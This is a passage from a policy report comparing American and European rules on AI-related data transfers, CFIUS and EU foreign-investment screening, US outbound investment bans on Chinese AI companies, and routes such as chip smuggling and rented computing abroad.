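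The greater danger for the hospital is probably legal, since American agencies are not very likely to want a Belgian patient's blood results. If the Court of Justice annuls the framework while the hospital relies on it, the hospital will have no grace period unless the authorities grant one in practice. It should have standard clauses ready in the same contract and a second model it could switch to. The open-weight option avoids the transfer problem completely, but the hospital would have to run the system itself and perhaps use a weaker model.

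### Use three: evaluation and incident data

Data protection law is a smaller obstacle to cooperation between the AI Office and CAISI than officials sometimes suggest. Most evaluation results are scores, methods and descriptions of a model's behaviour, which are not personal data. Trade secrets and classified material are harder to share, although the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators with which it has a confidentiality arrangement.

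Incident files are different because the logs of an attack can contain users' conversations, employees' names and the data that the model stole. The Data Privacy Framework does not cover a transfer to CAISI, because only organisations under the authority of the FTC or the US Department of Transportation can join it. The AI Office could remove the personal details first, which will often be enough. When it is not, EU law allows public bodies to transfer personal data under an administrative arrangement approved by a data protection authority. Securities regulators have used one since 2019 to pursue fraud across borders. The two AI agencies could copy it without waiting for the Latombe appeal, although they too would have to consider American surveillance law. American rules pose no comparable obstacle, since the EU is not a country of concern.

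### Could the two sides share a list of risky destinations?

The United States and the European Union already coordinate on data to a small extent. An American company that sells sensitive data in bulk to a European buyer must have the buyer agree by contract not to resell it to the six countries on an American list. European companies therefore apply that list without any EU vote.

An official common list would be much harder. The GDPR lets the Commission recognise countries as safe destinations for data, but not blacklist unsafe ones. A list based on national security would need the support of the member states, which disagree about China and have little reason to treat Cuba as a data threat. The US government can also change its own list without asking the EU. In January 2026, however, the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU designate countries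 that pose cybersecurity concerns. If that becomes law, it would be a better legal basis for a common list than the GDPR.

The two sides could more easily agree on which companies and types of data pose a risk. Both worry about genomes, soldiers' locations and large sets of health records. American officials investigate who really owns a foreign data buyer, and Ireland's data protection authority has examined Chinese surveillance law in detail. Each side could use the other's findings while applying its own rules.

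A shared list would not make data transfers between the EU and the United States more legally secure, because the Court of Justice would still examine whether American law protects Europeans, even if the two governments agreed closely about China.

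## How does each side screen foreign investment in AI companies?

A foreign investor who buys part of an AI company can gain access to its data and technology without any file leaving the country. Both sides therefore screen foreign investors as well as data transfers. In the United States, the federal committee CFIUS reviews these deals, while in the EU each member state decides on investments in companies in its own territory. A new EU regulation will require every member state to screen investments in some AI companies from January 2028, but national governments will still make the decisions.

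### Which deals can CFIUS review?

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, which consists of nine departments and White House offices. The committee may consider only a deal's effect on national security.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Under the definition in eCFR's *Control*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, an investor can have control without a majority if a dominant minority stake, board seats or a contract lets it decide important matters.

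Since 2020, CFIUS has also been able to review smaller stakes in businesses dealing in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Under the rule, as published on the legal reference site FindLaw, a stake of any size qualifies if it gives the investor a board seat or observer, access to non-public technical information, or a part in important decisions.

Many AI companies probably fall in this group because of the data they hold, such as health information on more than a million people. Making AI does not by itself qualify a company, because critical technologies are mostly those under US export controls, and most commercial AI software is not among them. The AI diffusion rule would have added the weights of the most advanced closed models, had it survived. It is unclear whether an individual letter like the one Anthropic received in June would make a model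 a critical technology.

Filing is voluntary except in two situations:

- The company has critical technology, and it would need US export authorisation to send that technology to the investor or the investor's owners.
- A foreign investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a company from the sensitive group, and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the investor.

Parties who skip a mandatory filing risk a fine of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Parties to other deals often file voluntarily, because a cleared deal is normally safe from a second review. CFIUS has no deadline for reviewing a deal that wasn't filed, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes.

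### From filing to a presidential order

The parties can file a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. CFIUS can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review itself or say that it cannot decide from the declaration alone. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days. CFIUS can add an investigation of another 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances, and the President then has 15 days to decide. A difficult case can therefore take 120 days, or longer if the parties withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the review period.

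If CFIUS finds a risk, it first looks for conditions that would remove it. For instance, it might bar the investor from seeing source code or require that American citizens run a security team. If no conditions would be enough, CFIUS can refer the deal to the President, who must announce any decision publicly. Most parties abandon the deal before that point, and the public may never learn that CFIUS objected.

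### The fast track for trusted investors

In February 2025 President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum directing the Treasury to speed up reviews for investors from allied and partner countries. Sovereign wealth funds can qualify, Pillsbury notes, but investors must avoid partnering with foreign adversaries.

The result is the Known Investor Program, in which frequent investors answer detailed questions about themselves before they have a particular deal to file. The Treasury can then concentrate on the terms of each deal. Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) reports that the proposed criteria cover an investor's record with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties and "Adversary Countries", but do not formally limit the program to particular countries. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known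 Investor Program* (2026) adds that these ties extend to personnel and supply chains.

In September 2026 the programme was still a pilot, and its participants were confidential. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge, expected it to go live early in 2027 but said it would not "formally change the timetable", according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026). Trusted investors may therefore get a quicker answer, but they are not entitled to one.

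Under an older, more generous exemption, approved investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand do not have to file with CFIUS, and CFIUS cannot review their non-controlling stakes. No EU country is on the list.

### What the EU is changing

The EU's 2019 regulation set up a way for governments to warn each other about foreign investments but did not require them to screen those investments. As a result, according to the preamble to its successor, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the Screening of Foreign Investments in the Union* (2026), some investors entered the common market through countries that had no screening. Others used subsidiaries inside the EU to buy companies, which the 2019 rules did not cover.

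Parliament approved the new regulation on 19 May 2026 and the Council on 8 June. It entered into force on 16 July, and most of it will apply from 17 January 2028, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026). Until then, the 2019 regulation and existing national laws still apply.

From 2028 every member state must require approval before a foreign investor completes a deal in certain sensitive fields. The list in the text from the Council of the EU (2026) covers companies that research or develop two kinds of AI technology:

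- general-purpose models suitable for space or defence uses, and systems based on them
- general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and systems based on them

The regulation borrows the second category from the AI Act, so the compute threshold that triggers safety duties will also help determine which investments need approval. Read literally, the words "systems based on such models" could cover not just the big developers but also a ten-person start-up whose product runs on a model from OpenAI. The list leaves out most specialised AI, such as a small model that inspects welds, though a member state can choose to screen investment in that too.

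The EU regulation exempts purely financial stakes. It applies where an investor gains "effective participation" in running the company, which can include significant board representation without control. Member states may set their own voting thresholds, so the same stake can need approval in one country but not in another.

| | CFIUS | EU regulation from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The committee, but only the President can block | The member state where the company is |
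| Filing | Mostly voluntary | Mandatory in the listed fields |
| First stage | 30 days (declaration) or 45 (notice) | Up to 45 days |
| Second stage | 45 days, rarely 60, plus 15 for the President | No common limit |
| Review of a deal nobody filed | At any time | For at least 24 months after completion, if filing was mandatory |
| Court review | Very limited | Right to an effective remedy |

### Why the final decision stays national

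The host country must notify the other members and the Commission of a deal in a listed field within 15 days of the filing if the investor is controlled by a foreign state, is under EU sanctions, or has a bad record from earlier screening. It has 45 days for most other cases that go to an in-depth investigation and affect other members. Other governments then have 20 days to comment, and the Commission has 30 to issue an opinion. Both get more time if they need more information. The host country normally cannot decide until these periods end.

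The EU member state screening the investment must give the comments "due consideration", meet the critics if they ask, and explain any disagreement within seven days of its decision. But it can still approve a deal that everyone else opposed.

The legal reason is that the treaty leaves national security to each member state, and the practical one is that much of the evidence comes from national intelligence services, which are reluctant to share it. The weakness of this arrangement is that a government that badly wants the jobs can accept a risk that falls partly on its neighbours. The duty to explain makes this more embarrassing but does not prevent it. A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* predicts that the process will become more harmonised but that substantial differences between countries will remain.

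### How many deals do they stop?

The American figures below come from CFIUS's annual report to Congress for 2025. The European figures are from the Commission's report on 2024 and are approximate.

| | CFIUS, 2025 | EU member states, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 207 notices and 140 declarations | 3,100 requests and own-initiative cases |
| Closer examination | 114 investigations | 41% formally screened |
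| Cleared with conditions | 15 notices | 9% of decided cases |
| Withdrawn | 61 notices, of which parties refiled 51 | 4% of decided cases |
| Decided at the top or prohibited | 2 presidential decisions | 1% of decided cases prohibited |

Europe's case total is nine times the American one, but this doesn't mean Europe screens nine times as strictly, because the totals are counted differently. The European total adds up national systems with different thresholds, includes many files that turned out not to need screening, and can count one deal several times if it affects several countries. The American total counts a refiled notice twice and leaves out many deals whose parties saw no risk, because filing is mostly voluntary.

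The figures for blocked deals are even less comparable. A presidential decision can be an approval with conditions, and some of the ten abandoned American deals failed for commercial reasons. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) finds that CFIUS effectively blocked slightly more deals than the year before, possibly because parties filed more sensitive ones. Both sides still let the great majority of deals through. CFIUS cleared 67% of its cases in the first stage, not counting the more than 120 days when a lack of government funding paused its deadlines.

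The American figures also do not show how AI companies fare, because CFIUS sorts companies by standard industry codes, which have no category for AI. The closest evidence is on critical technologies, where investors from allies such as Japan, France and Germany led the 166 deals and Chinese investors took part in eight, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Yet *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that Chinese investors filed the most notices overall.

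### One deal in Munich and Boston

A hypothetical company in Munich makes a health-coaching app that runs on a frontier model. Its Boston subsidiary holds health data on two million Americans. A fund managed in Singapore wants to buy 15% of the Munich company, with a seat on each company's board. A Gulf state's sovereign wealth fund supplied 60% of the investing fund's money but owns no part of the firm that manages it.

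In the United States, the health data puts the subsidiary in the sensitive group, and the board seat brings the deal under CFIUS. The Gulf state's involvement would not make filing mandatory, because the fund's 15% stake is below the 25% threshold and, for a fund of this type, the test is who owns the manager, not who supplied the money. Filing would be mandatory only if the app contained technology that needed an export licence. The fund would still be wise to submit a declaration. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 92 of 140 deals on the declaration alone.

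Germany might not review the deal today. Its review thresholds since 2021 have been 10% of the votes for the most sensitive companies, 20% for listed AI technologies and 25% for most others. The app probably belongs to the last group. The economics ministry could still review the deal if the board seat and other rights gave the fund as much influence as a larger shareholder, but one seat would rarely do that. The thresholds may change, since Germany is preparing a new investment control act that should take account of the EU regulation, according to Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation*.

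From January 2028 the app would probably be on the EU's list, because it is based on a systemic-risk model. Germany would have to approve the purchase in advance if a 15% stake and a board seat amounted to effective participation. The Gulf money would also matter more than it would in Washington, because the EU regulation treats "significant funding" by a foreign government as a form of control. Germany would then have to notify the other members and the Commission by day 15. The Commission could answer as late as day 45, so Germany could not normally approve the deal before then.

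The difference would be larger if an American firm managed the fund. According to an example in the American rules, reproduced by eCFR, CFIUS generally cannot review a foreign investor's stake in a fund with an American manager if the investor has no control over the fund and no access to the company's technical information. Germany treats an American fund as foreign, just as it does one from Singapore.

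Suppose both governments reviewed the deal and saw a risk. CFIUS might deny the fund's director access to the American health data, while Germany might require the company to store Europeans' data in the EU. The company could meet both conditions. But a stake in the Munich parent is also an indirect stake in the Boston subsidiary, so if either government refused the deal, the fund would have to restructure it or drop it, even if the other was willing to allow it.

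### What may the two governments tell each other?

CFIUS must keep a filing confidential, including its existence. But American law lets the Treasury share information with an allied government as far as national security requires, and the parties can consent to further sharing. So the Treasury could warn the German government about the fund's Chinese business partners even if the fund objected.

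The new EU regulation allows member states and the Commission to cooperate with foreign screening authorities. However, they may use information from each other only for the purpose for which they received it, unless the originator agrees otherwise. If France told Germany something about the fund, Germany would need French consent to pass it on to CFIUS.

The easiest solution is for the fund to sign a waiver that lets both authorities discuss the whole file. Merging companies often do this when competition authorities on several continents review their deal. Neither side requires a waiver for investment screening, and an investor with something to hide would refuse to sign one, though the authorities would learn something from the refusal.

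### What would closer alignment take?

The two sides promised in August 2025 to cooperate on investment reviews but did not say how. Agreeing on common risk criteria would be the easiest first step, because their criteria already overlap. Both sides ask whether a foreign state is behind the investor, what technology and personal data the investor would gain access to, and whether the investor could disrupt an important supply. Under the new EU regulation, the Commission can assess the risks of particular technologies and investors and share the results with member states through a secure database. The Commission could prepare such an assessment of AI with the US Treasury without a new law.

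The United States and the EU would find it harder to agree on which countries are dangerous. The American fast track uses a list of adversaries, whereas national screening rules in the EU must not discriminate between non-EU countries. One European criterion is whether the investor's home country makes companies share information with its intelligence services "without due process or oversight mechanisms", which could be awkward for Americans. The drafters were probably thinking of China, but a European official could at least raise the question about the United States, because European judges have twice found American safeguards inadequate for personal data. The US government would reply that it has courts and oversight boards.

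Recognising vetted investors would save companies the most time. Investors from EU countries appear 46 times in the list of declarations for 2025, nearly a third of all entries. The United States could add EU countries to its short list of exempt allies if they have robust screening and coordinate with American officials. The new regulation should help members meet the screening requirement. A European fast track could not favour investors for being American, but it could accept any investor with a clean record, roughly as the Known Investor criteria do.

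Such trust has limits, because an investor's nationality reveals little about who owns it. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* (2026) describes how CFIUS once flagged one German company's purchase of another because a Chinese investment firm owned the buyer and the target had operations in the United States. The two sides would be safer accepting each other's verified facts about an investor than each other's approvals. Each could then update the facts when the owners changed.

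Joint monitoring of conditions would matter in fewer cases but might help most in those. Someone has to check for years afterwards that a director has no access to the data. Under the new regulation, member states must try to help each other with this, but there is no such arrangement with the United States. In the example, both governments could use matching contract clauses, without a treaty, to require the company to hire the same independent monitor, who would report to both.

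### Is screening a cover for protectionism?

Critics of screening say that governments use it to protect domestic companies from foreign competitors, and some cases support them. President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in January 2025 on national security grounds, although Japan is a close ally. Democrats and Republicans had both opposed the deal during an election year. Trump allowed it in June after the companies gave the US government a "golden share", with a say over matters such as plant closures, which have more to do with jobs than with security. In France, the finance minister opposed a Canadian bid for the supermarket chain Carrefour in 2021, citing food security.

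European law protects against this better than American law does. Under the new regulation, restrictions need grounds such as "genuine and sufficiently serious threats to a fundamental interest of society", and the parties can challenge them in court. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary could not block the purchase of a gravel quarry merely to secure local building supplies. American courts can check whether CFIUS gave a company a fair procedure, but they cannot overrule the President's judgment that a deal is dangerous.

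The high approval rates suggest that neither side normally uses screening for protectionism, but this evidence is imperfect because investors who expect a refusal don't file. With AI, the motive probably also depends on the kind of deal. A government that blocks a minority stake usually hurts its own start-up, which needs the money. But if France blocked an American company's takeover of Mistral, it could honestly cite security while also keeping its best-known AI developer French.

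The EU may separate security from economic aims more clearly by regulating the economic aims in their own law. In March 2026 the Commission proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act that would attach conditions to foreign investments in strategic sectors. Raphaël Glucksmann, who steered the screening regulation through Parliament, presented the proposal as the next step in the fight for Europe's "independence and sovereignty", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Protecting EU strategic sectors from risky foreign investments* (2026). Foreign investors may dislike such a law even more than screening. But if governments pursue industrial goals openly under one law, they have less excuse to pursue them in the name of security under another, and CFIUS would more easily trust European screeners' risk assessments.

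## Who controls investment in AI companies abroad?

Inbound screening does not stop an American or European fund from investing in a Chinese AI company. Since January 2025 the United States has banned some of these investments. In October 2026 it proposed to ban nearly all of them, apart from purchases of listed shares. The EU has asked its member states to study such deals but has not restricted them.

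### What comes with the money

Chinese developers can raise plenty of money at home, so cutting off American capital would achieve little by itself. The US government worries more about the help that comes with the money. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the proposal for a wider rule, the executive order behind the current rule refers to "intangible benefits" that often accompany American investments and help companies succeed. A well-known Californian venture capital firm can introduce a start-up to engineers and customers, advise its managers from a seat on the board, and make other investors more willing to join. Export controls cover little of this help because the firm can provide it without transferring any controlled technology.

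Congress considered restricting outbound investment in 2018, when it strengthened CFIUS, but dropped or weakened the idea after pressure from business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). It reformed export controls instead. President Biden returned to the idea in an executive order of August 2023, and the Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025.

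### The American rule in force

The rule binds "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. An American company must also take all reasonable steps to stop foreign firms it controls from making banned investments. The law firm Foley Hoag notes that a foreign company does not become a US person just because it has an American subsidiary, although the subsidiary itself is a US person.

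The rule applies to investments in companies from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on AI, chips or quantum technology. It also covers investments in a company elsewhere that has a stake in such a business and depends on it for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending, according to the regulation's text as reproduced by WilmerHale (2024). The rule therefore covers investment in a Cayman Islands holding company whose only real business is an AI company in Shanghai.

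Lawyers sometimes call the programme "reverse CFIUS", but officials do not review deals one by one. Investors must determine for themselves whether a deal is banned or must be reported. Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions* sets out the AI bans, and Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Final China Outbound Investment Rule* gives the lower compute threshold for AI deals that need only be reported.

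| The Chinese company develops an AI system that is | An American investor |
|---|---|
| built only for, or intended for, military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | may not invest |
| trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | may not invest |
| trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes | may not invest |
| designed for military or surveillance use among other uses, or intended for hacking tools or the control of robots | must report the deal |
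| trained with more than 10^23 FLOP | must report the deal |
| none of these | may invest freely |

The investor has 30 days after completing a deal to report it.

The compute threshold for a ban is the same one the EU's AI Act uses to presume systemic risk, and it is an equally weak measure of what a model can do. DeepSeek's V3, the model behind the chatbot that alarmed American officials in January 2025, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Judged by compute alone, an American fund could have bought a stake in DeepSeek and reported it afterwards.

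Several kinds of investment are exempt:

- An investor may buy publicly traded securities. McDermott's *OISP’s publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act* adds that this exception does not apply if the investor gets more than the standard protections of a minority shareholder.
- A passive investor may put up to $2 million into a fund that invests in China, or more if the fund promises by contract not to use that money for banned deals.
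- Employees may accept shares as part of their pay.
- The Treasury may exempt a particular deal in the national interest.

The exemption for publicly traded shares fits the concern that investors pass on know-how, because someone who buys a few shares in Hong Kong doesn't advise the company. But it also leaves a large gap in the restrictions. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and its rival MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so Americans can generally buy their shares.

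An investor that breaks the rule faces a civil fine of up to twice the value of the deal or about $378,000 (in 2025), whichever is higher. Wilful violations are crimes that carry up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also make the investor sell the stake.

The Treasury considers what an investor could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", so ignorance is a weak defence. Such an inquiry includes putting questions to the company, seeking written guarantees and searching public databases. Developers often keep secret how much compute they use for training, so a fund may have to ask, and an evasive answer counts as a warning sign.

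In the programme's first 21 months, venture capital firms, asset managers, banks and individuals sent the Treasury about 100 reports of investments in chips and AI. That is about five a month, far fewer than the filings CFIUS receives. The reports are weak evidence of how well the bans work, because an investor who obeys a ban has nothing to report.

### The COINS Act and a ban without thresholds

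In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which it attached to the annual defence bill. A future president can no longer abolish the programme by revoking Biden's order. But the Treasury still defines most of the technical limits, so a later administration could loosen them by changing the rule, and the act lapses after seven years.

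The COINS Act adds supercomputing and hypersonic weapons to the sectors covered by U.S. outbound investment rules, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered. It included Venezuela only while the Maduro regime remained in power, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). That condition is probably why the Treasury left Venezuela out of the proposed rule.

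The Treasury published that proposal on 22 October 2026. For AI, it drops the compute thresholds and the distinction between banned and reportable deals. It would bar Americans from investing in any company in the listed countries that develops a "super intelligence system", the administration's term for an AI system (WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026)). According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. The ban would therefore apply to a Chinese start-up that makes parcel-sorting robots as well as to DeepSeek.

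The law firm Wiley, in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), calls the changes to the covered technologies and countries "modest". That is hard to reconcile with the AI clause or the new ban on investment in much of biotechnology. However, Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the proposal would exclude investments of $50,000 or less and keep the exception for stock purchases.

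Rhodium Group explains the flat ban by arguing that AI advances too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The DeepSeek example supports this. A flat ban is also easier to run with few staff. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but the Treasury had asked for less than $10 million and seven new posts, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). But the Treasury would stop receiving reports on smaller AI deals, which are one of its few direct sources of information about this market.

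The proposal would make two other changes that matter in Europe. American executives at foreign companies must already stay out of decisions on banned deals. They would also have to report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. The proposal would also treat a company as Chinese, wherever its headquarters are, if its main business activities are in China or a Chinese person can direct its management. Rhodium Group links this change to Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore. The Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment in Manus by the American firm Benchmark.

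The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The tiered rule stays in force until then, and the new rule would not apply to earlier deals.

### What the EU has asked for

In its 2023 economic security strategy, the Commission announced its interest in outgoing investment. It published a discussion paper in January 2024 and the results of a public consultation that July, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission urges member states to review outbound investments* (2025). On 15 January 2025, two weeks after the American rule took effect, it recommended that member states review the deals their investors had made since the start of 2021 in AI, chips and quantum technology.

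The recommendation does not bind governments or restrict investors. It names no country of concern, so a Dutch investment in a Californian AI company is in principle as open to review as one in a Chinese company. Reuters reported at the time that the review could lead to measures to protect the EU's economic security.

Member states sent interim reports in July 2025, and their final ones were due by 30 June 2026. The Commission was then to decide whether the risks called for a common policy. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), written before that deadline, noted that no details of any EU screening mechanism were available yet. It remains unclear what the final reports found and whether a legislative proposal will follow.

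Most European governments have little power to stop an outgoing investment unless it breaches export controls or sanctions. EU sanctions restrict some investment in Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the largest practical difference from American policy concerns China.

### If a Paris fund takes the place of a Californian one

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to raise $100 million. A Californian fund wants to invest $30 million in exchange for shares and a board seat. The American rule forbids the investment. If the fund invested anyway, it could face a civil fine of up to $60 million and an order to sell.

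A fund in Paris could take the same stake on the same terms without asking anyone, provided that its managers and investors are European. But the American rule still covers many funds that look European:

- If one of the partners in Paris is an American citizen, she must keep out of the decision, because the rule forbids Americans to knowingly direct a deal that they could not make themselves.
- If an American pension fund wants to put $50 million into the Paris fund and knows that it is likely to invest in Chinese AI, it needs a contractual promise that its own money will not go into banned deals.
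- If an American firm controls the Paris fund, that firm must try to prevent the investment.

If the Chinese company had used only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the Californian fund could invest today and report the deal within 30 days, but the October proposal would bar the investment. If the company were listed in Hong Kong, the fund could buy ordinary shares under both the current rules and the proposal, but it could not take the board seat.

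The developer in Hangzhou can use the money from Paris to buy the same chips and hire the same engineers as before, but it does not get the Californian firm's contacts or reputation. If the Treasury is right that these matter more than the capital, a European substitute only partly defeats the ban. A large European investor with good connections in Silicon Valley would defeat more of it.

### Does such substitution happen?

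The Congressional Research Service reports that American business groups have long warned that foreign firms could take over any business American companies lose in China. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury similarly worries that American drug companies would lose access to Chinese research while European ones kept theirs. Both are predictions about what competitors will do, and neither is evidence that European funds have replaced American ones in Chinese AI.

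American investors used to be important backers of Chinese AI companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted 401 deals with American participants between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of all investments in these companies. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of the money invested in the companies over that period. But that sum includes money from Chinese and other investors, so the American share was smaller. The figures also predate the restrictions and the current generation of models, so they are a poor guide to what American funds would invest now.

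Much of Europe's direct investment in China, by contrast, comes from large manufacturers, above all German car and chemical companies, which mostly build factories. European venture capital, which would have to replace any lost American funding, is several times smaller than its American counterpart. But a car company's joint venture on driving software could pass on more know-how than many venture capital deals, so venture capital totals alone would understate Europe's role.

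Chinese money is probably the more important substitute. A Chinese hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early models, and Alibaba and Tencent have backed several of its competitors. If Chinese investors fill most of the gap, a European ban would barely reduce how much money Chinese developers can raise, though it could still limit their foreign contacts.

The member states' reviews could help settle whether European investors replaced American ones, because they cover deals from before and after the American rule took effect in January 2025. Researchers could compare European investment in Chinese developers above and below the rule's threshold for a ban. A rise mainly among those above it, which Americans can no longer finance, would suggest substitution. A general rise would be much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's success drew the world's attention to Chinese AI in the same month.

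### Should the EU match the American rule?

The main argument for matching rules is that one country's ban works badly if foreign investors can replace its own. American funds then lose business while the Chinese company still gets its money. The COINS Act directs the administration to coordinate with other countries and encourage them to set up similar programmes. The European Commission said when it issued its recommendation that it looked forward to working with allies on outbound screening. The United States and the EU promised to cooperate on it in their August 2025 trade statement. Rhodium Group expects the US government to press its partners harder once the new rule is in place, using the security clauses in its trade deals.

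The EU also has its own reasons to control investment in AI companies abroad. A European fund that helps a Chinese company build surveillance or military AI creates a risk for Europe whether or not an American fund wanted the deal.

Opponents in Europe reply that the flows are too small to justify a law, since every fund would have to check its investments to catch a few risky ones. This objection is reasonable against a broad ban but weaker against a narrow one, because forbidding deals that hardly anyone makes places little burden on investors. The flows could also grow if Americans have to leave the market.

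A harder problem is who would decide. Dechert says progress has been slow because investment policy is still mainly up to member states. The Commission has more power than this suggests, because the EU has treaty powers over foreign direct investment and has used them for its rules on inbound screening. But those powers do not fully cover small venture capital stakes, national governments would insist on deciding questions of national security, and the treaty protects the free movement of capital even to countries outside the EU. An EU law on outbound investment would therefore probably resemble the one on inbound screening, with common procedures and national decisions. A fund that expected a refusal in one member state might then set up in another.

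The cost to venture capital is also a fair concern. European start-ups already find it harder than American ones to raise large sums, and a fund that must investigate every Chinese link has less time and money for other work. Jason Chipman of WilmerHale told Wiseman and Tang that the American proposal alone would require "more substantial compliance programs". European funds with American partners will need some of these programs anyway, so a European law would cost them less if it used the American definitions.

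Copying the American definitions is also risky, because they keep changing. If the EU had adopted the tiered rule in 2025, it would now have to either keep thresholds that the Treasury plans to drop or ban investment in every Chinese company that makes a robot. Such a broad ban would be hard to defend in a European court as a proportionate restriction on capital.

A more realistic start would be a duty to report investments in AI companies in high-risk countries, combined with a ban on financing military and mass surveillance systems. The United States has received five reports a month, which suggests that the paperwork would be manageable, and the reports would show whether European money is replacing American money. A European law could also free some European funds from having to follow American restrictions on top of European ones, because the current American rule lets the Treasury exempt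 certain deals involving countries that address the same risks themselves.

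## Do third countries exploit the differences?

Third countries benefit from American and European AI policy in many ways, but seldom because the two sides' rules differ. The clearest exception is chipmaking machines, which Chinese factories kept buying from the Netherlands after the United States restricted its own suppliers. Most other cases result from weak enforcement or a decision one government made alone.

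### What counts as exploitation

Advocates of transatlantic coordination often argue that China and others play the United States and the EU off against each other. The claim is almost impossible to test in this form, because any success by a third country could count as evidence. Under a stricter definition, a country or firm exploits a gap only if it gains something that a joint US-EU rule would have denied it.

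If American law bans the sale of a machine to a factory in Shanghai but Dutch law allows it, the factory can exploit the difference by buying a Dutch machine, a sale that a joint rule would have stopped. Buying smuggled American chips doesn't exploit a difference, because the sale is already illegal and a smuggler could break a joint rule just as easily. If one government could easily have closed a gap alone, its choice not to is a better explanation for the gap than the lack of a common rule.

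| Route | Best-documented case | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Servers allegedly sent to China through Southeast Asia | Weak enforcement of American law |
| Rented computing | Chinese developers in Malaysian data centres | American choice, changed in November 2026 |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML's sales to China in 2023 | Different American and Dutch rules |
| Moving a company's seat | Manus in Singapore | Unclear American definition of a Chinese company |
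| Ownership disputes | Nexperia | Dutch and American steps without a joint plan |
| Gulf investment | Chip exports to Abu Dhabi and Riyadh | American choice, and competition among EU members |
| Open-weight models | Chinese models in American companies | Both sides allow them |
| Diplomacy | The US-China truce of October 2025 | American choice |

### Smuggled chips

Nvidia and other American companies design most of the advanced AI chips that Chinese developers want, and US export controls apply to these chips anywhere in the world. Smugglers typically sell them to a buyer in a permitted country, who sends them on to China.

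In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people, but not the company, over servers from the American company Super Micro Computer. The three had allegedly sent at least $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China, according to Choudhury's *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes how the group allegedly fooled inspectors. In August 2025 a compliance team counted 2,107 servers, but prosecutors say these were nonworking dummies and the real equipment had already gone to China. That December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, a broker and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty.

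This is one of five federal cases, with 14 defendants in all. In a Los Angeles case, the labels listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and the paperwork looked valid because exports to those countries didn't require a licence at the time. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips ended up in China.

Nobody knows how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that the number was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

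A common US-EU rule would have made little difference to these cases, because the exports were already illegal and the transit points were in Southeast Asia. The weak point is enforcement. Calcara and Meyers write that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, mostly approves customers one at a time and reacts to violations after they happen. European customs officers could help by reporting suspicious shipments, which current laws already allow.

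The US government has also chosen to allow some chip sales to China. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip close to the cutting edge, in return for a 25% fee to the government.

### Rented computing

Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia-chip servers there to train an AI model. Companies widely considered this legal because no chips entered China.

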